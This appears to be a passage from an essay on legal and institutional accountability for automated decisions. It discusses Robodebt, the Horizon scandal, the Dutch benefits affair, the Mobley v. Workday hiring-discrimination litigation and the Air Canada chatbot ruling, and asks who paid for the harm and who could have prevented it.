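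All four organisations were clearly legally responsible for their decisions, but they denied the problem for years. Supporters of the institutional view can reply that legal responsibility isn't enough, and that the organisations failed to justify their conduct when people asked. But an outsider cannot force an agency to justify its conduct if it conceals its records. Officials or companies kept Robodebt's legal advice and Fujitsu's error log from the people who needed them. The cases therefore favour the third view, that the whole process must be open to review, provided that the records go to somebody who doesn't depend on the agency to select them.

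iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission wanted agencies to explain their automated processes in plain language and to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. That would give claimants reasons and let outsiders look for faults affecting many people at once.

### Dividing liability between supplier and deployer

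The deployer is usually the first to answer to the person affected, because it made the decision. If it has to pay compensation, it may be able to recover some of the money from the supplier, depending on their contract. Suppliers often limit their liability in these contracts, which is one of the barriers Nissenbaum described. The person affected normally has no contract with the supplier and needs another legal basis to sue it.

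Product liability law helps in only some cases. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It generally would not cover someone who only lost money because a fraud model wrongly flagged her.

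American discrimination law may give people a more direct claim against a supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him, one within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that discrimination law did not apply to it as a software vendor. Judge Lin allowed the case to continue because the relevant laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. She reasoned that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated the job of rejecting or advancing candidates to its tools. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

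Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that sold employers a hiring tool, knowing but not telling them that it screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that if the vendor could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be. She contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet company whose customer sorts applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire, so its maker is not an agent. On this reasoning, a supplier is more likely to share liability when its component plays a larger part in the decision.

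### "None of the decisions"

The remaining claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Employers can also be liable for this. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) summarises the principle that an employer is responsible for a discriminatory outcome whether it built or bought the tool. Workday's liability would therefore add a second defendant without releasing its customers.

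In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for people aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the legal test at that stage a low bar. HR Dive reports that she later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants.

Her decision of 22 June 2026 dealt with California law. Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected this argument and held that a company in Workday's position answers directly for its own part in the conduct. She also allowed a claim that the software used signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. But she dismissed one plaintiff's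 new claim of racial discrimination because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

In the latest ruling, the court refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age discrimination question, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026. No ruling has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue that Workday's tools applied common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once whether the results were discriminatory. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject the group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and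 managers decide whom to reject, and that each employer chooses which features to switch on. If so, the court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

This argument leaves out the influence a recommendation can have on the person who makes the decision, which the Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers demonstrated. Even if an employer had the final say on rejecting an applicant, the software may still have affected the decision.

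Workday also argues there is no evidence its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, both at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who were hired had little reason to join the lawsuit. A better test would compare how often each employer rejected older applicants before and after it turned a feature on.

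The plaintiffs will find it harder to show who was scored. An applicant rejected by email usually cannot tell whether a model ranked her, let alone why. A log like the one for claim 4417 would show whether it did, but only the employer or the supplier could have kept one. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

### An airline and its chatbot

In 2024, Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

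Montgomery sees Workday's defence as the inverse of Air Canada's. The airline said the software acted independently, while Workday says people made the decisions. Either argument would, if accepted, move responsibility away from the organisation making it. Air Canada's argument would have left Moffatt with nobody to sue, because a chatbot has no money and cannot appear before a tribunal. Workday's would leave applicants free to sue employers, but each applicant would have to find out which employers had used the tools and bring many separate claims.

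The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer, because Moffatt had a record of the answer and Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website. Opacity is no obstacle when the harmful output is plainly false. It matters much more in Mobley's case, because a single rejection cannot show whether the software treats older applicants unfairly.

The decisions also offer limited help to the invented benefits agency's claimants. The airline's case suggests that the agency could not deny responsibility for information they received from its model, though a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Suing the supplier would be harder. The ruling in *Mobley* relies on the words "any agent" in employment discrimination laws, and a benefits law may have no similar wording. The supplier could also argue that the agency had caused the fault if it had trained the model on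 the agency's mistaken fraud records.

### Who paid, and who could have prevented the harm

Taxpayers paid most of the compensation. The Australian government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled the debts based on averaging. Michigan refunded about $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement. The British government had paid more than £1 billion to Horizon's victims by mid-2025. Fujitsu acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute, but had paid nothing into the compensation schemes by then. The fine on Uber would be an exception if it survives the appeal, because Uber would pay it rather than taxpayers.

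Having to pay compensation gives a public body less reason to prevent harm than it gives a company, because the officials who made the decisions do not pay. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, the money moved from one part of the state to another. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but an election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister afterwards.

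Individual officials sometimes faced consequences, usually late. Australia's Public Service Commission had found seven current and former officials in breach of their obligations by June 2024, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. Possible penalties for serving staff ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The Public Service Commission had found 12 officials in breach by the time it finished that September. The National Anti-Corruption Commission initially declined to investigate the six people referred to it, saying that this would not add value in the public interest. It later investigated them and found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

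Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face prosecution. The commission could compel them to answer its questions, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that this protection always accompanies the power to compel evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that, without the answers, there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

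Many people who could have prevented the harm were clearly warned. Officials knew of legal doubts about Robodebt before it began, the Dutch tax authority had a memo from its own lawyer, and the Post Office had advice from its barrister. No one needed to understand a complex model to heed these warnings. Subpostmasters went to prison and welfare recipients borrowed money to repay debts they did not owe, while most of the people who ignored or concealed the warnings kept their freedom and savings.
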